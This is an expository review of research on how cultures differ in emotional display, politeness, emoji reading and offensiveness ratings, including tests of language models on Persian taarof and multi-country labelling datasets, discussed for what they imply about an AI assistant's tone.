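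*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports larger differences. The researchers trained statistical models to predict people's feelings from their facial movements. A model trained on Americans predicted other Americans' feelings well, with a correlation of 0.70, but had almost no ability to predict Japanese people's feelings (0.01). A model trained on Japanese people reached 0.80 in Japan, which shows that their facial movements did contain information about their feelings. It also worked fairly well on Americans (0.54). The researchers conclude that people in the two countries express emotion in systematically different ways.

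Training and instructions shape all the wording of an AI assistant's reply, so its tone is more like a posed expression than the involuntary look on an athlete's face at the moment of defeat. If this comparison holds, tone is the kind of expression that varies more across cultures. This inference from faces to text is tentative until it is tested directly.

### Feelings people would like to have

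While display rules concern the feelings people show, the psychologist Jeanne Tsai's affect valuation theory concerns the feelings they want to have. *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?* explains that the theory separates actual affect, the feelings people have, from ideal affect, the feelings they would like to have. Culture strongly influences ideal affect. East Asian cultures tend to value calm and serenity over excitement, which can disturb relationships. People in Latin America tend to value excitement more, because lively displays of good feeling help relationships. People whose feelings are further from their ideal report more severe depression, so the gap also seems to matter for health.

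Latin American countries usually count as collectivist, as East Asian ones do. The theory therefore predicts a difference that individualism scores alone would miss.

Ideal affect may also influence whom people choose. *Self- and Other-Orientation in High Rank* cites an experiment in which imaginary job applicants who expressed excitement were more likely to be hired in the United States than in China. Chief executives seem to differ in the same way. *Association of intensity and dominance of CEOs' smiles with corporate performance* compared photographs of 251 chief executives of Western companies with those of 158 from other countries, such as China, Japan and South Korea. Smile intensity averaged 3.09 for the Western executives and 1.14 for the others, a difference of 0.86 standard deviations. If one executive were picked at random from each group, the Western one would have the bigger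 smile about 73 times in 100.

The photographs are weaker evidence about preferences than the hiring experiment. They may reflect local customs for corporate portraits, and they don't show that employees or investors would trust a leader less for smiling differently.

Larger surveys support the East Asian part of the theory but not a general explanation. *Mental Balance in 116 Nations* found that the preference for a calm life over an exciting one was highest in East Asia. But national wealth did not predict that preference, and cultural measures such as collectivism predicted it only weakly. The authors say little is known about why it varies around the world. A developer could not safely infer an unstudied country's ideal affect from its scores on other cultural scales.

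The theory would apply to an assistant's replies, such as "Great news, your code works now!" and "The code now works." A user who values excitement may find the first pleasant and the second flat, while one who values calm may prefer the second, though both could agree about which is more enthusiastic. This prediction extends the theory, but it would be simple to test.

### Smiling strangers in 44 cultures

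According to a Russian proverb, smiling for no reason is a sign of stupidity. Krys, Vauclair and colleagues (2015), in *Be Careful Where You Smile*, tested whether people in different places judge smiling strangers this way. They analysed ratings from 4,519 students in 44 cultures. Each student saw photographs of eight people, four smiling and four not, and rated them on words such as "smart", "stupid", "honest" and "false". Half the students saw a given person smiling and half saw the same person with a neutral face, so differences between the people photographed could not explain the results.

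The table gives the effect of a smile in six of the countries, in standard deviations. A positive number means students rated smiling people higher.

| Country | Intelligence | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | +1.01 | +0.43 |
| China | +0.54 | +0.53 |
| United States | +0.15 | +0.50 |
| Argentina | +0.04 | -0.03 |
| Russia | -0.28 | +0.21 |
| Japan | -0.41 | +0.47 |

Smiling made people seem more intelligent in 18 cultures and less intelligent in six, with no reliable difference in the other 20. Smiling people seemed more honest in 37 cultures and did not seem reliably less honest in any. Geography did not predict the results well, since China and Japan were near opposite ends of the range for intelligence.

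The Japanese and American results best separate recognising a friendly face from approving of it. Smiling raised ratings of honesty by almost the same amount in both countries, so the Japanese students evidently saw something good in it. Yet they rated the smiling person as less intelligent, while the Americans rated the person as slightly more intelligent. This pattern is hard to explain as one group's failure to recognise a friendly face. The evidence is incomplete, however, because the only direct check that people saw the smiles as friendly took place in Poland, where students rated the smiling faces as more joyful and sociable.

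Krys and colleagues predicted that where life feels unpredictable, a confident smile would seem out of place and therefore foolish. In line with this, the effect of smiling on judged intelligence correlated at 0.63 with uncertainty avoidance as measured by GLOBE, a large study of culture and leadership. Uncertainty avoidance is how far a society uses rules and planning to make life predictable. But the correlation with Hofstede's measure of uncertainty avoidance was -0.30, which makes the explanation less convincing.

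The explanation for honesty has stronger support. A smile is easy to fake, and people who often encounter dishonesty have reason to discount it. Smiling improved judgments of honesty less in more corrupt countries. This result held for several measures of corruption and after controlling for wealth.

Culture changed the effect of a smile only modestly. This influence accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in intelligence ratings and 4 per cent for honesty, leaving other factors aside. The students also knew nothing about the situation, and a smile from a doctor who has just given good news would probably not seem foolish anywhere. Most of the students were also looking at foreigners, since the faces were European American, African American and Indian.

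If friendly wording works like a smile, a cheerful opening could make an assistant seem both more honest and less competent to the same reader. Asking users about honesty and competence separately would be better than asking only whether they like the reply, because the two effects could cancel out in a single rating.

### Do display rules apply to a machine?

Strictly speaking, a display rule governs the difference between what someone feels and what they show. Many users assume that an assistant feels nothing, so for them it has no anger or disappointment to soften or hide. But people also use display rules to judge others, and a reader can find a reply inappropriately cheerful without any theory of what happens inside the model. Display rules might therefore apply to an assistant as expectations that users have of it. The rest of this argument is inference from research on people.

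Since the rules depend on who is present and how they are related, how users apply them to an assistant would depend largely on what they take it to be. Some may treat it as a clerk, which would give them the higher status, and they would expect it to stay pleasant even when they are rude. Norms for how staff should treat customers differ between countries, but in many of them customers would probably dislike visible irritation from a clerk.

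In Matsumoto's 1990 study, Americans accepted negative emotions more readily in close relationships, while Japanese participants found them more fitting towards outsiders and people of lower status. An American who thinks of the assistant as a friend might therefore welcome "Honestly, this loan worries me." A Japanese user might find the same sentence more awkward from a friend than an American would.

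Reactions to an assistant seen as an expert are harder to predict. If a Japanese user sees it as a senior adviser, the 1990 results suggest that it could acceptably show some displeasure with a careless plan. But *Self- and Other-Orientation in High Rank* reports that Japanese people are less likely than Americans to agree that power entitles a person to display any emotion they want. Ideal affect might matter too, since users in East Asia may prefer a calm expert and users in the United States a more enthusiastic one.

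The role people give the assistant could also create differences between countries that share the same display rules. Suppose people in two countries have identical norms for clerks and friends, but most users in one country treat the assistant as a clerk and most in the other treat it as a friend. The two groups would rate the same reply differently, and a researcher might mistake this for a difference in norms. The same person can also change the assistant's role several times in a day, asking it to track a parcel in the morning and talking to it about a divorce at night.

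An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving people in two countries identical replies from an assistant described as a customer service agent, a financial adviser or a companion. Other participants would read the same replies attributed to a human in each role. If the gap between countries changed with the role, and changed in the same way for humans and machines, display rules would be a good explanation. If the gap stayed the same in every role, that would suggest a more general cause, such as ideal affect.

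Researchers could also repeat the film experiment with a talking assistant in place of the experimenter. If Japanese viewers smiled during the surgery film with only the assistant present, they would be treating it as an audience, whatever beliefs about machines they reported.

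## Studies of politeness and directness in writing

Research on politeness is more relevant to an assistant's written replies than research on faces and voices, because it deals with wording. Linguists have mostly studied how people phrase requests, criticism and refusals, and they disagree about whether the motives behind the phrasing are the same across cultures.

### Brown and Levinson's theory

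The most influential account of politeness is Brown and Levinson's *Universals in language usage* (1978). They compared three unrelated languages (Tamil in south India, Tzeltal in southern Mexico, and English in Britain and the United States) and found that speakers constructed polite remarks in very similar ways. To explain this, they proposed that everyone cares about "face", a public self-image with two sides. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference.

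Many ordinary acts threaten face. Criticism threatens the positive face of the person who receives it, and a request threatens the negative face of the person who has to deal with it. According to the theory, speakers judge how serious a threat is from three things, which Brown and Levinson add together:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the act, D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition their culture considers the act. The greater the weight, the more carefully a speaker will phrase the remark. Suppose someone has to tell a writer that an essay is bad, and D, P and R are each scored from 1 to 5. If the writer is a close friend, D might be 1, P 1 and R 4, which gives a weight of 6. If the writer is a new boss, D might be 3 and P 5. R is still 4, so the weight rises to 12.

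An assistant's users have face to lose, though the assistant itself presumably does not. *Agentic Large Language Models* reviews research suggesting that people apply social rules to computers even when they know that no person is behind them. The table shows how an assistant might use each of the theory's main strategies to tell a user that a history essay would fail.

| Strategy | Possible reply |
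|---|---|
| Bald statement | "This essay would fail. It describes the war but doesn't explain what caused it." |
| Positive politeness | "You tell this story really well, and the siege is gripping. Let's add an argument about causes, because without one it would fail." |
| Negative politeness | "I'm sorry to say this, and your teacher may disagree, but the essay might not pass as it stands. It could perhaps say more about causes." |
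| Hint | "The question asks about causes. Teachers often look for that first." |
| Avoidance | The assistant corrects the spelling and doesn't mention the grade. |

The replies are ordered from the greatest risk to face to the smallest. Positive politeness shows appreciation, while negative politeness apologises, hedges and leaves the user room to disagree. Politeness and directness are separate here, since the second reply states the verdict as directly as the first. The hint doesn't state the verdict, so some users will miss it.

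Readers often cannot tell whether a remark is a hint. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, collected feedback that 156 people and three language models gave on performances and creative work. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) then tested a model judge on 135 of these remarks. It identified all 31 bald statements but only one of the 14 hints. The researchers think this is because the original annotators knew what the speaker privately thought. "It was interesting" is a hint if the speaker would have given the performance zero out of three, but otherwise it may be meant literally. Like the judge, a user reading an assistant's feedback cannot see a private rating.

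Zhao and Hawkins also found that the models relied more on negative politeness than people did, even when the work was good. They worry that readers will take hedged praise as criticism. Yet human evaluators preferred the models' feedback to people's in 66 per cent of comparisons. The evaluators knew the speaker's real opinion and were comparing remarks addressed to someone else, so their preference is weak evidence of whether recipients would understand the feedback. The experiment was conducted only in English, with models from 2024.

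Brown and Levinson's theory allows for large cultural differences. Criticising a teacher might have a much higher R (degree of imposition) in one country than in another, and people in both could still be following the same formula. This makes the theory flexible but hard to refute. Unless researchers measure distance, power and imposition separately from the politeness they want to explain, they can attribute almost any difference in wording to a different R. Pizziconi, in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, defends much of the theory but agrees that it relatively neglects R.

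### Politeness as rank and place

In *Reexamination of the universality of face*, the linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto (1988) questioned whether the theory fits Japanese. In her view, Japanese speakers care less about protecting their own territory than about their position in a group and whether others accept them.

One of her examples is the sentence "Today is Saturday". In Japanese it can end in *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*, depending on whom the speaker is addressing. Stating the day of the week threatens nobody's face, but the speaker still has to choose a level of politeness. Softening threats to face therefore cannot be the only purpose of polite language.

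Sachiko Ide, another Japanese linguist, distinguished two kinds of politeness. As Pizziconi explains, "volition" covers the strategies a speaker chooses, such as joking or hedging, while "discernment" means using the forms that suit each person's rank and role. Ide and her colleagues thought both exist everywhere, but that discernment matters more in Japanese and volition more in American English.

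The Chinese linguist Gu Yueguo objected to Brown and Levinson's account of offers and invitations. They held that an invitation puts pressure on the guest and so threatens negative face. Gu argued that in Chinese it ordinarily doesn't. A host who keeps pressing a guest to stay for dinner after the guest has said no is being warm.

Some defenders reply that the formula already covers rank. When the listener has more power, P rises, the weight rises with it, and the speaker picks a politer verb ending. Pizziconi points out that this reply doesn't explain why "Today is Saturday" should count as a threat at all.

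Pizziconi's own defence of the theory works better against another of Yoshiko Matsumoto's examples. When Japanese people meet, they often say *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, which literally asks the other person to treat them well. Matsumoto saw this as a polite imposition, which the theory would struggle to explain. Pizziconi points out that *doozo* appears in invitations and pleas but not in ordinary requests, and that Japanese speakers use the phrase's humble verb form for actions that benefit the other person, or at least do no harm. She concludes that the phrase is a ritual way of treating someone as important enough to grant favours, which makes it positive politeness. She also notes that Japanese speakers can hedge without honorifics, for example by turning "You're overexcited" into a tentative question.

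Haugh (2005), in *The importance of "place" in Japanese politeness*, proposes that Japanese people show politeness by acknowledging each other's "place", meaning both the group a person belongs to and where that person stands in relation to others. He accepts that they dislike impositions but denies that negative face explains their politeness. When an outsider phones a company, for instance, a secretary will often use humble forms about his own boss, where rank alone would call for respectful ones. In this call, the boss belongs to the secretary's group, and the secretary is being modest on the group's behalf. Haugh also thinks that Ide's concept of discernment is too rigid, because Japanese speakers vary their honorifics more than fixed rules would allow.

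Part of the dispute may be about the word "politeness". In *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, Dimitrova-Galaczi argues that separating the everyday notion from the theoretical one would settle some of it. Brown and Levinson mainly explain how people soften a difficult message. The Japanese critics have shown that a speaker may have to take a social position before there is anything to soften, and Brown and Levinson's defenders have no good answer.

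This makes it hard to compare an assistant's tone across languages. An English reply can leave the relationship between user and assistant vague, but the verbs in a Japanese translation must mark a level of politeness. If Japanese raters dislike the bald version of the essay feedback, they may be reacting to its bluntness or to a verb ending that the English version doesn't have.

### What people agree on

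In the early 1990s, the psychologists Thomas Holtgraves and Joong-Nam Yang gave Americans and South Koreans the same situations and compared how they judged and phrased requests. Song (2014), in *Politeness in Korea and America*, cites their work for the view that politeness has the same goals everywhere, such as saving face and avoiding conflict. But Holtgraves and Yang also found that the other person's relative status affected Koreans more than Americans, so the formula's power term matters to both groups but has more weight for Koreans. *An Analysis on Politeness in Koreans' Request Realization* summarises earlier research that found Japanese and Korean speakers more sensitive to power and group solidarity than speakers of American English.

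In a larger comparison in the 1980s, the linguist Shoshana Blum-Kulka and her colleagues gave speakers of several languages the same unfinished dialogues and asked them to fill in the missing request. Stock indirect phrases such as "Could you…?" were common in every language, but Argentinian Spanish speakers made direct requests much more often than Australian English speakers did.

Blum-Kulka also asked Hebrew and English speakers to rate requests for directness and politeness separately. Both groups rated hints the least direct, but they rated stock phrases like "Could you…?" as more polite than hints. This goes against Brown and Levinson's ranking, in which hints protect face better. Hints probably seemed less polite because they make the listener do extra work. If the same is true of criticism, the hint about the essay could seem less polite than the apologetic version, as well as being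 easier to miss.

People can also use different words to reach the same goal. Lee and Park, in *Why Koreans Are More Likely to Favor "Apology"*, had 224 people write an e-mail asking for a favour, and gave another 807 a questionnaire that included a typical e-mail making such a request. Koreans tended to favour apologising for the request, and Americans thanking the reader. An assistant that begins a clarifying question with "Sorry to trouble you" might therefore seem considerate to a Korean user and slightly odd to an American one.

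In other comparisons, cultures don't divide neatly into polite and impolite, or by the type of politeness they prefer. Zheng (1994), in *The Facework Differences Between Chinese and American*, asked 72 Americans and 79 Chinese people which strategies they would be likely to use. The Chinese participants reported more positive politeness, more indirectness and more negative politeness.

Most of this research concerns requests, whereas an assistant mostly answers them. It also tends to measure what people write, or say they would write, which may differ from what they like to read. Someone who writes deferential e-mails to a manager may be happy with blunt answers from a machine.

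### Emoji

Assistants can also convey tone with emoji. In *Individual differences in emoji comprehension*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 270 English and 253 Chinese adults which of six emotions each of 24 emoji showed. The emoji came from Apple, Android, Windows and WeChat, a messaging app that is very popular in China but little used in Britain. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the expected emotion, averaged over the six emotions.

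| Emoji from | English participants | Chinese participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 84 | 66 | 18 |
| Apple | 81 | 66 | 15 |
| Windows | 78 | 62 | 16 |
| WeChat | 74 | 68 | 6 |

The English participants did better on every set, but their lead was much smaller on WeChat, where the Chinese participants were ahead on the surprised, disgusted and angry faces. This looks like a general English lead combined with the in-group advantage that some researchers have found with voices.

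Chen and colleagues concluded that the platform did not explain the cultural differences, but they tested whether platform was a link between culture and accuracy. It could not have been, because everyone saw all four sets. Their table shows that the gap between the groups changes from one set to another, which is the relevant comparison.

The biggest disagreement was over sad emoji. English participants gave the expected answer 91 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the set, and Chinese participants only 56 to 62 per cent. Differences in familiarity explained a small part of this. The two groups agreed much more about happy faces, which Chinese participants labelled as happy at least 90 per cent of the time. But Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that Chinese internet users often use the happy face sarcastically. A reader can recognise a smiling face and still take it as sarcastic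 at the end of a message. The experiment showed emoji without any text, so it could not detect this and may have missed the misunderstanding that matters most for an assistant that ends its corrections with a smiling emoji.

### High-context and low-context cultures

The American anthropologist Edward Hall divided cultures by how much people put into words. In "high-context" cultures, such as Japan, people leave much of the meaning to the situation and shared knowledge, while in "low-context" cultures, such as Germany, they state it. A developer could easily turn this into a rule that the assistant should hint to users in Japan and speak plainly to users in Germany.

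*A cross-cultural study of requests in Chinese and German* fits the division, as it found German requests more direct than Chinese ones. But in *The Perceived Value of Direct and Indirect Influence Strategies* (1993), American, Japanese and Korean students all said they would try direct strategies first when influencing someone and indirect ones only as a last resort. The Japanese and Korean students were less confrontational than the Americans. If their reports are accurate, they wanted to be clear without being harsh, and an assistant that only hinted would not suit them.

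English doesn't fit the division well either. Its speakers routinely phrase requests and invitations as questions, although they supposedly say what they mean. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka noted that a literal Polish translation of "Would you like to have dinner tonight?" would sound like a real question rather than an invitation.

Hall based his division on observation and did not measure countries on a scale, so the division gives no reliable way to place a new country. It also treats directness as a property of a whole culture, though the same person may ask for a favour indirectly and criticise a friend's cooking to their face. An assistant would benefit more from knowing how people in a country handle particular acts, such as refusing a request or correcting a mistake.

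### Taarof: polite words, wrong response

The most detailed test of language models on one culture's politeness concerns *taarof*, a Persian system of ritual offers and refusals. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time," but the passenger is supposed to insist on paying. A foreigner who thanks the driver warmly and leaves without paying is polite by the standards of many other countries but has misunderstood the offer.

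For *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) built 450 role-play scenarios from academic and cultural descriptions of taarof, and five native Persian speakers reviewed them. Each scenario specifies a place, two roles, a situation and an opening remark. Taarof is expected in about 70 per cent of the scenarios and would be out of place in the rest, such as when an employee offers the chief executive a special tea from home and a refusal could seem disrespectful.

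The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. GPT-4 compared each reply with a description of the expected behaviour and marked it as right or wrong. The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, in three groups of 11. The table shows the percentage of responses that met the expectation. Heritage speakers are people with a family connection to the language who typically grew up elsewhere.

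| Group | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Models, prompted in English | 34–42 | 76–93 |

The models did about as well as non-Iranians where taarof was expected. Everyone did better where it was out of place, unsurprisingly, since someone who has never heard of taarof will be right by default. The models were best at scenarios about gifts, perhaps because several other cultures also expect people to refuse a gift at first. They were worst at making requests and handling compliments. Non-Iranians sometimes took offence at a ritual phrase. When a host offered a guest a chocolate and said "I won't take no for an answer", one participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

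Gohari Sadr and colleagues also ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, a standard politeness classifier. It rated 84.5 per cent of them as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent met Persian expectations. A developer who relied on the classifier would conclude that the model was doing well.

However, the two figures measure different things, because the classifier grades wording and the expectations mostly concern actions, such as refusing, insisting or playing down an achievement. "That's very kind, thank you so much!" is politely worded even if the passenger should have refused the ride. The study therefore shows that polite wording doesn't guarantee appropriate behaviour. It doesn't show how rude the failed replies would seem, because the researchers didn't ask Iranian readers to rate their tone.

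All five models did better when prompted in Persian. On the scenarios where taarof was expected, DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent, which put it above the heritage speakers, who had worked in English. GPT-4o gained 33.1 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku 25.2, while Llama 3 and Dorna gained 12.8 and 11.0. For the three larger models, removing the words "in Iran" from the English prompts made little difference, so their replies seem to have depended more on the language of the prompt than on the stated country. An Iranian who writes to an assistant in English may therefore get less suitable replies than one who writes in Persian, even after mentioning that the conversation takes place in Iran.

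Some of the correct answers relied on bad reasoning. GPT-4o met the expectation in 43.6 per cent of scenarios when the user was a woman and 30.9 per cent when the user was a man. In one scenario, a woman offered to pay for dinner, and the model insisted on paying because men customarily pay. Insisting was correct, but the taarof rule applies to both sexes, and nobody had told the model that it was a man. A judge that only checks whether the reply meets the expectation can still mark this one as fully correct.

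Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained Llama 3 on pairs of suitable and unsuitable replies, then tested it on 105 scenarios it had not seen. Its score where taarof was expected rose from 37.2 to 79.5 per cent, close to that of native speakers. Its score where taarof was out of place also rose, from 63.0 to 70.4 per cent, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. Without training, putting 12 worked examples in the prompt raised the first score to 57.6 per cent.

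The study has several limits:

- With 11 people in each group, one unusual participant could shift a group's average by several points. The 40-point gap between native speakers and non-Iranians is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.
- The judge already had the expected answer. It agreed with human labels on 94 per cent of a sample of 50 replies, which shows that it could apply the answer key, not that the key was right. Native speakers departed from the key almost one time in five, and they may know acceptable responses that it leaves out.
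- GPT-4 also wrote variations of the scenarios and some of the training replies. Part of the improvement from training could come from learning to write replies of a kind that GPT-4 recognises as correct.
- Each test was a single exchange, while real taarof often goes back and forth several times.
- The models played Iranian employees, guests and passengers. Iranian users may not want an assistant to perform taarof when it is speaking as itself. They may still need it to recognise taarof, for example when they ask whether a colleague's invitation was sincere.

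The models also date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Current assistants may well do better, given how much a small model gained from modest training, but there is little published evidence either way. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still uses the taarof study as its main demonstration of the problem. It predicts that memory and more information about the user will help models adapt to that user's norms, but notes that few studies have tested this.

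*No Universal Courtesy* (2026) examines the user's politeness instead of the assistant's. It tested polite and impolite prompts on five models in English, Hindi and Spanish. Polite prompts improved the average quality of responses by up to 11 per cent, but the effect varied with the language and the model. If users in one country write more bluntly than users in another, the same assistant could give them somewhat different answers. A comparison of their ratings would then reflect differences in both their taste and the answers they had read.

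## Datasets where many countries label the same text

Developers train software to detect abusive posts and unsafe chatbot replies using examples that people have labelled. A few research teams have had people in many countries label the same texts. If Brazilians call a comment offensive more often than Dutch people do, the difference must come from the raters, who may have different norms, understand the comment differently or use the rating scale differently. In preference datasets such as PRISM, people rate their own conversations, so differences between raters are harder to separate from differences between texts.

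Datasets where many countries label the same text are scarce. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for safety datasets that recorded both where raters came from and basic facts such as their age and gender. They found eight among 1,062 candidates. Most of the eight concern insults, hate speech or dangerous content, which are more extreme than anything an assistant normally writes.

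### Offensive comments in 21 countries

*D3CODE* has the most raters of the eight datasets. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English social media comments on a five-point scale from 0 ("not offensive at all") to 4 ("extremely offensive"). Each person rated about 40 of the 4,554 comments, and at least three people in each of eight world regions rated each comment.

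Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) analysed these ratings by region in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and differences between regions remained after controlling for age, gender or social status. The table shows the two highest and two lowest regions. The Sinosphere here means China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam.

| Region | Average rating | Agreement within the region | Agreement with other regions |
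|---|---|---|---|
| Arab countries | 1.19 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Latin America | 1.13 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Oceania | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Sinosphere | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The agreement scores are 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) proposed dividing the score for agreement within a group by the score for its agreement with outsiders, to see whether the group has a shared view of its own. A ratio above 1 means that people agree more with their own group. In D3CODE the ratio was highest for sub-Saharan Africa (1.36) and North America (1.31), and it was 1.00 for the Sinosphere. But the scores are all close to 0, so two Australians agreed about a given comment only slightly more than an Australian and an Egyptian did.

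Regional averages also hide differences between countries. China averaged below 0.6, the lowest of any country, while Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaged above 1.2. Chinese norms may explain the low figure, but the Chinese sample was also unusual, with more than two-thirds of participants aged 30 to 50. The regional differences remained when Davani and colleagues left China out.

Some of the disagreement could arise because people define "offensive" differently. To test this, the researchers defined "extremely offensive" language for half the participants as profanity, or strongly impolite, rude or vulgar language that uses fighting or hurtful words to insult a person or group. The differences between regions shrank a little. The F statistic, which compares those differences with what chance would produce, was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it. But the definition described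 only the top of the scale, and most ratings were near the bottom. It also used words such as "rude" that may mean different things in different places. A developer who wants raters in several countries to apply one standard for harshness would probably do better to give them example replies for each point on the scale.

### Dividing the variation

A simple formula helps to compare the influence of countries, individuals and texts:

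rating = overall average + country + person + text + remainder

Each term is an amount added or subtracted. Suppose the overall average is 1.0. If a country rates everything 0.2 higher than average, one of its residents rates 0.7 higher than her compatriots, and a comment is 0.5 worse than most, the formula predicts a rating of 2.4. If she gives it a 3, the remainder is 0.6. The remainder includes both carelessness and her particular reaction to that comment.

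If the terms are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up to the total variance, so each term's share can be expressed as a percentage. In D3CODE, Davani and colleagues attributed 39.5 per cent of the variance to differences between individuals, 2.9 per cent to country and 0.7 per cent to region. The other 57 per cent or so comes from differences between comments and from residual variation.

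The shares are easier to interpret as points on the scale. Ratings in D3CODE had a standard deviation of roughly 1.3, so a country typically differs from the overall average by about 0.25 points, and a person differs from their country's average by about 0.8. If one country were 0.25 points above the overall average and another 0.25 below, with 200 raters in each (close to the D3CODE average), the half-point gap would be about six times its standard error and almost certainly not due to chance. But if one person were picked at random from each country, the person from the more lenient country would be the stricter rater about one time in three, assuming differences between people are roughly bell-shaped.

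Saakyan and colleagues found a similar pattern in eight datasets. They grouped countries into cultural zones using values measured in the World Values Survey. Knowing a rater's zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters by about 5 per cent on average, roughly as much as knowing their age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity. In six of the datasets, the zone still helped predict ratings after accounting for those traits.

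These figures may understate the importance of culture, because the country term in the formula is the same for every text. If people in one country find mockery of religion worse than average and swearing milder than average, these differences could cancel out. The country term would then be zero, and the real disagreement would end up in the remainder. This is the case in the invented coffee business ratings where the order reverses.

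### Moral values and the limits of D3CODE

Davani and colleagues looked for traits that might explain why individuals differ so much. Participants filled in a questionnaire about six moral concerns. Two of them, Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), statistically accounted for part of the difference between regions. A person who scored one point above their country's average on Care, on a scale from 1 to 5, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For Purity, the figure was 0.05.

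These effects are small next to the typical 0.8-point difference between people from the same country, so most of that difference remains unexplained. The country average for Care had no significant effect, but with only 21 countries, the analysis could easily have missed a real one. The link between morals and ratings could also arise because some people tend to pick high numbers, which would lead them both to endorse moral statements strongly and to rate comments as very offensive.

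D3CODE is an imperfect guide to how people judge assistants, partly because all its participants reported good English. People in Cairo or Hanoi who read English well may know more about English-speaking norms than their neighbours do, in which case the study understates differences between countries. Participants could also answer "I do not understand this message", and those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. Americans are unlikely to have found the English harder, so some people elsewhere may have rated comments that they only half understood.

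The choice of comments also affects how much of the variance comes from differences between raters rather than between texts. Half the comments came from a pool weighted towards those that had divided earlier raters, and another 40 per cent mentioned a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. This left out most of the plainly harmless and plainly vile comments, which increases the raters' share of the variance. The comments about social groups caused the most disagreement between regions, and a rater may object to the opinion in them rather than the tone. One comment blamed feminism for transgender athletes. Majorities in four regions found it offensive and majorities in the other four did not, though a regional majority could consist of two people out of three.

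Finally, insults are much harsher than an assistant's curt replies. Nearly everyone would probably give "Nothing supports that" a 0 on a scale that ends in extreme offence, so the scale could not show whether the reply seems colder in one country than another.

### Conversations with chatbots

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to an assistant's replies, because its raters judged conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one part, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 ratings. The questions covered harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, so raters could judge a rude but harmless reply safe.

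The other part of DICES shows how much people disagree within one country. After careless raters were removed, it had 104 Americans who each judged the same 350 conversations. Of their ratings, 60 per cent were "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and 6 per cent "unsure". The majority verdict differed from a safety expert's in 34 per cent of conversations, mostly because the expert saw a danger that the majority did not.

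Saakyan and colleagues looked for texts that raters from only one cultural group would call unsafe. They divided countries into four groups by whether their values are more traditional or secular, and whether they emphasise survival or self-expression. About 10 per cent of the texts in most of the datasets fit this description, including 13.1 per cent in the American and Indian part of DICES. With a stricter threshold, the overall figure fell to about 3 per cent.

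Cultures can disagree about whether a tenth of the texts are unsafe and still rank all the texts in the same order. If one group is slightly stricter about everything, it will call some borderline texts unsafe that no other group does. That may explain much of the D3CODE result, where 289 of the 485 texts were unsafe only to the traditional, survival-oriented group.

That explanation is weaker for CREHate, a dataset introduced in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023). People in Australia, Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Africa labelled the same 1,580 English posts. In the analysis by Saakyan and colleagues, cultural zone explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation between these raters, so no zone was much stricter overall. Yet 11.1 per cent of the posts were judged unsafe by only one group. Some of these will be close votes, but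 the two results together suggest that people in different countries object to different posts.

Model judges could not replace the missing raters. Saakyan and colleagues trained or prompted four language models to predict each group's verdict. On D3CODE, the models did not consistently do better than simply labeling everything unsafe.

### Emotions about the same event

To respond with sympathy or congratulations, an assistant has to guess how the user feels about what happened. For *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 questions, such as how you would feel if you did not tip a waiter. At least five people in each of six countries answered in their own language by choosing joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or no particular emotion. The majority answer to the waiter question was guilt in the United States, Ethiopia, India and Mexico, but no particular emotion in Germany and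 the United Arab Emirates. When GPT-4 was told which country the person lived in, it predicted guilt for all six.

Germany and India had the same majority answer for only 29 per cent of the questions, the lowest figure for any pair of countries. The highest was 55 per cent, both for the Emirates and Germany and for the Emirates and Ethiopia. The figures are low partly because the researchers looked for events that different cultures would feel differently about. Two panels of five people from the same country would not always agree either, and the right benchmark for the 29 per cent would be how often they did.

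A newer dataset takes this selection further. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) used three language models to find scenarios likely to evoke different emotions in speakers of seven languages, then asked native speakers to label them. The resulting test is hard for models, and the best average score on the text scenarios was 47 per cent, with 14 emotions to choose from. The dataset cannot show how often cultures differ in ordinary life, because the researchers filtered out scenarios where the models predicted that everyone would feel the same.

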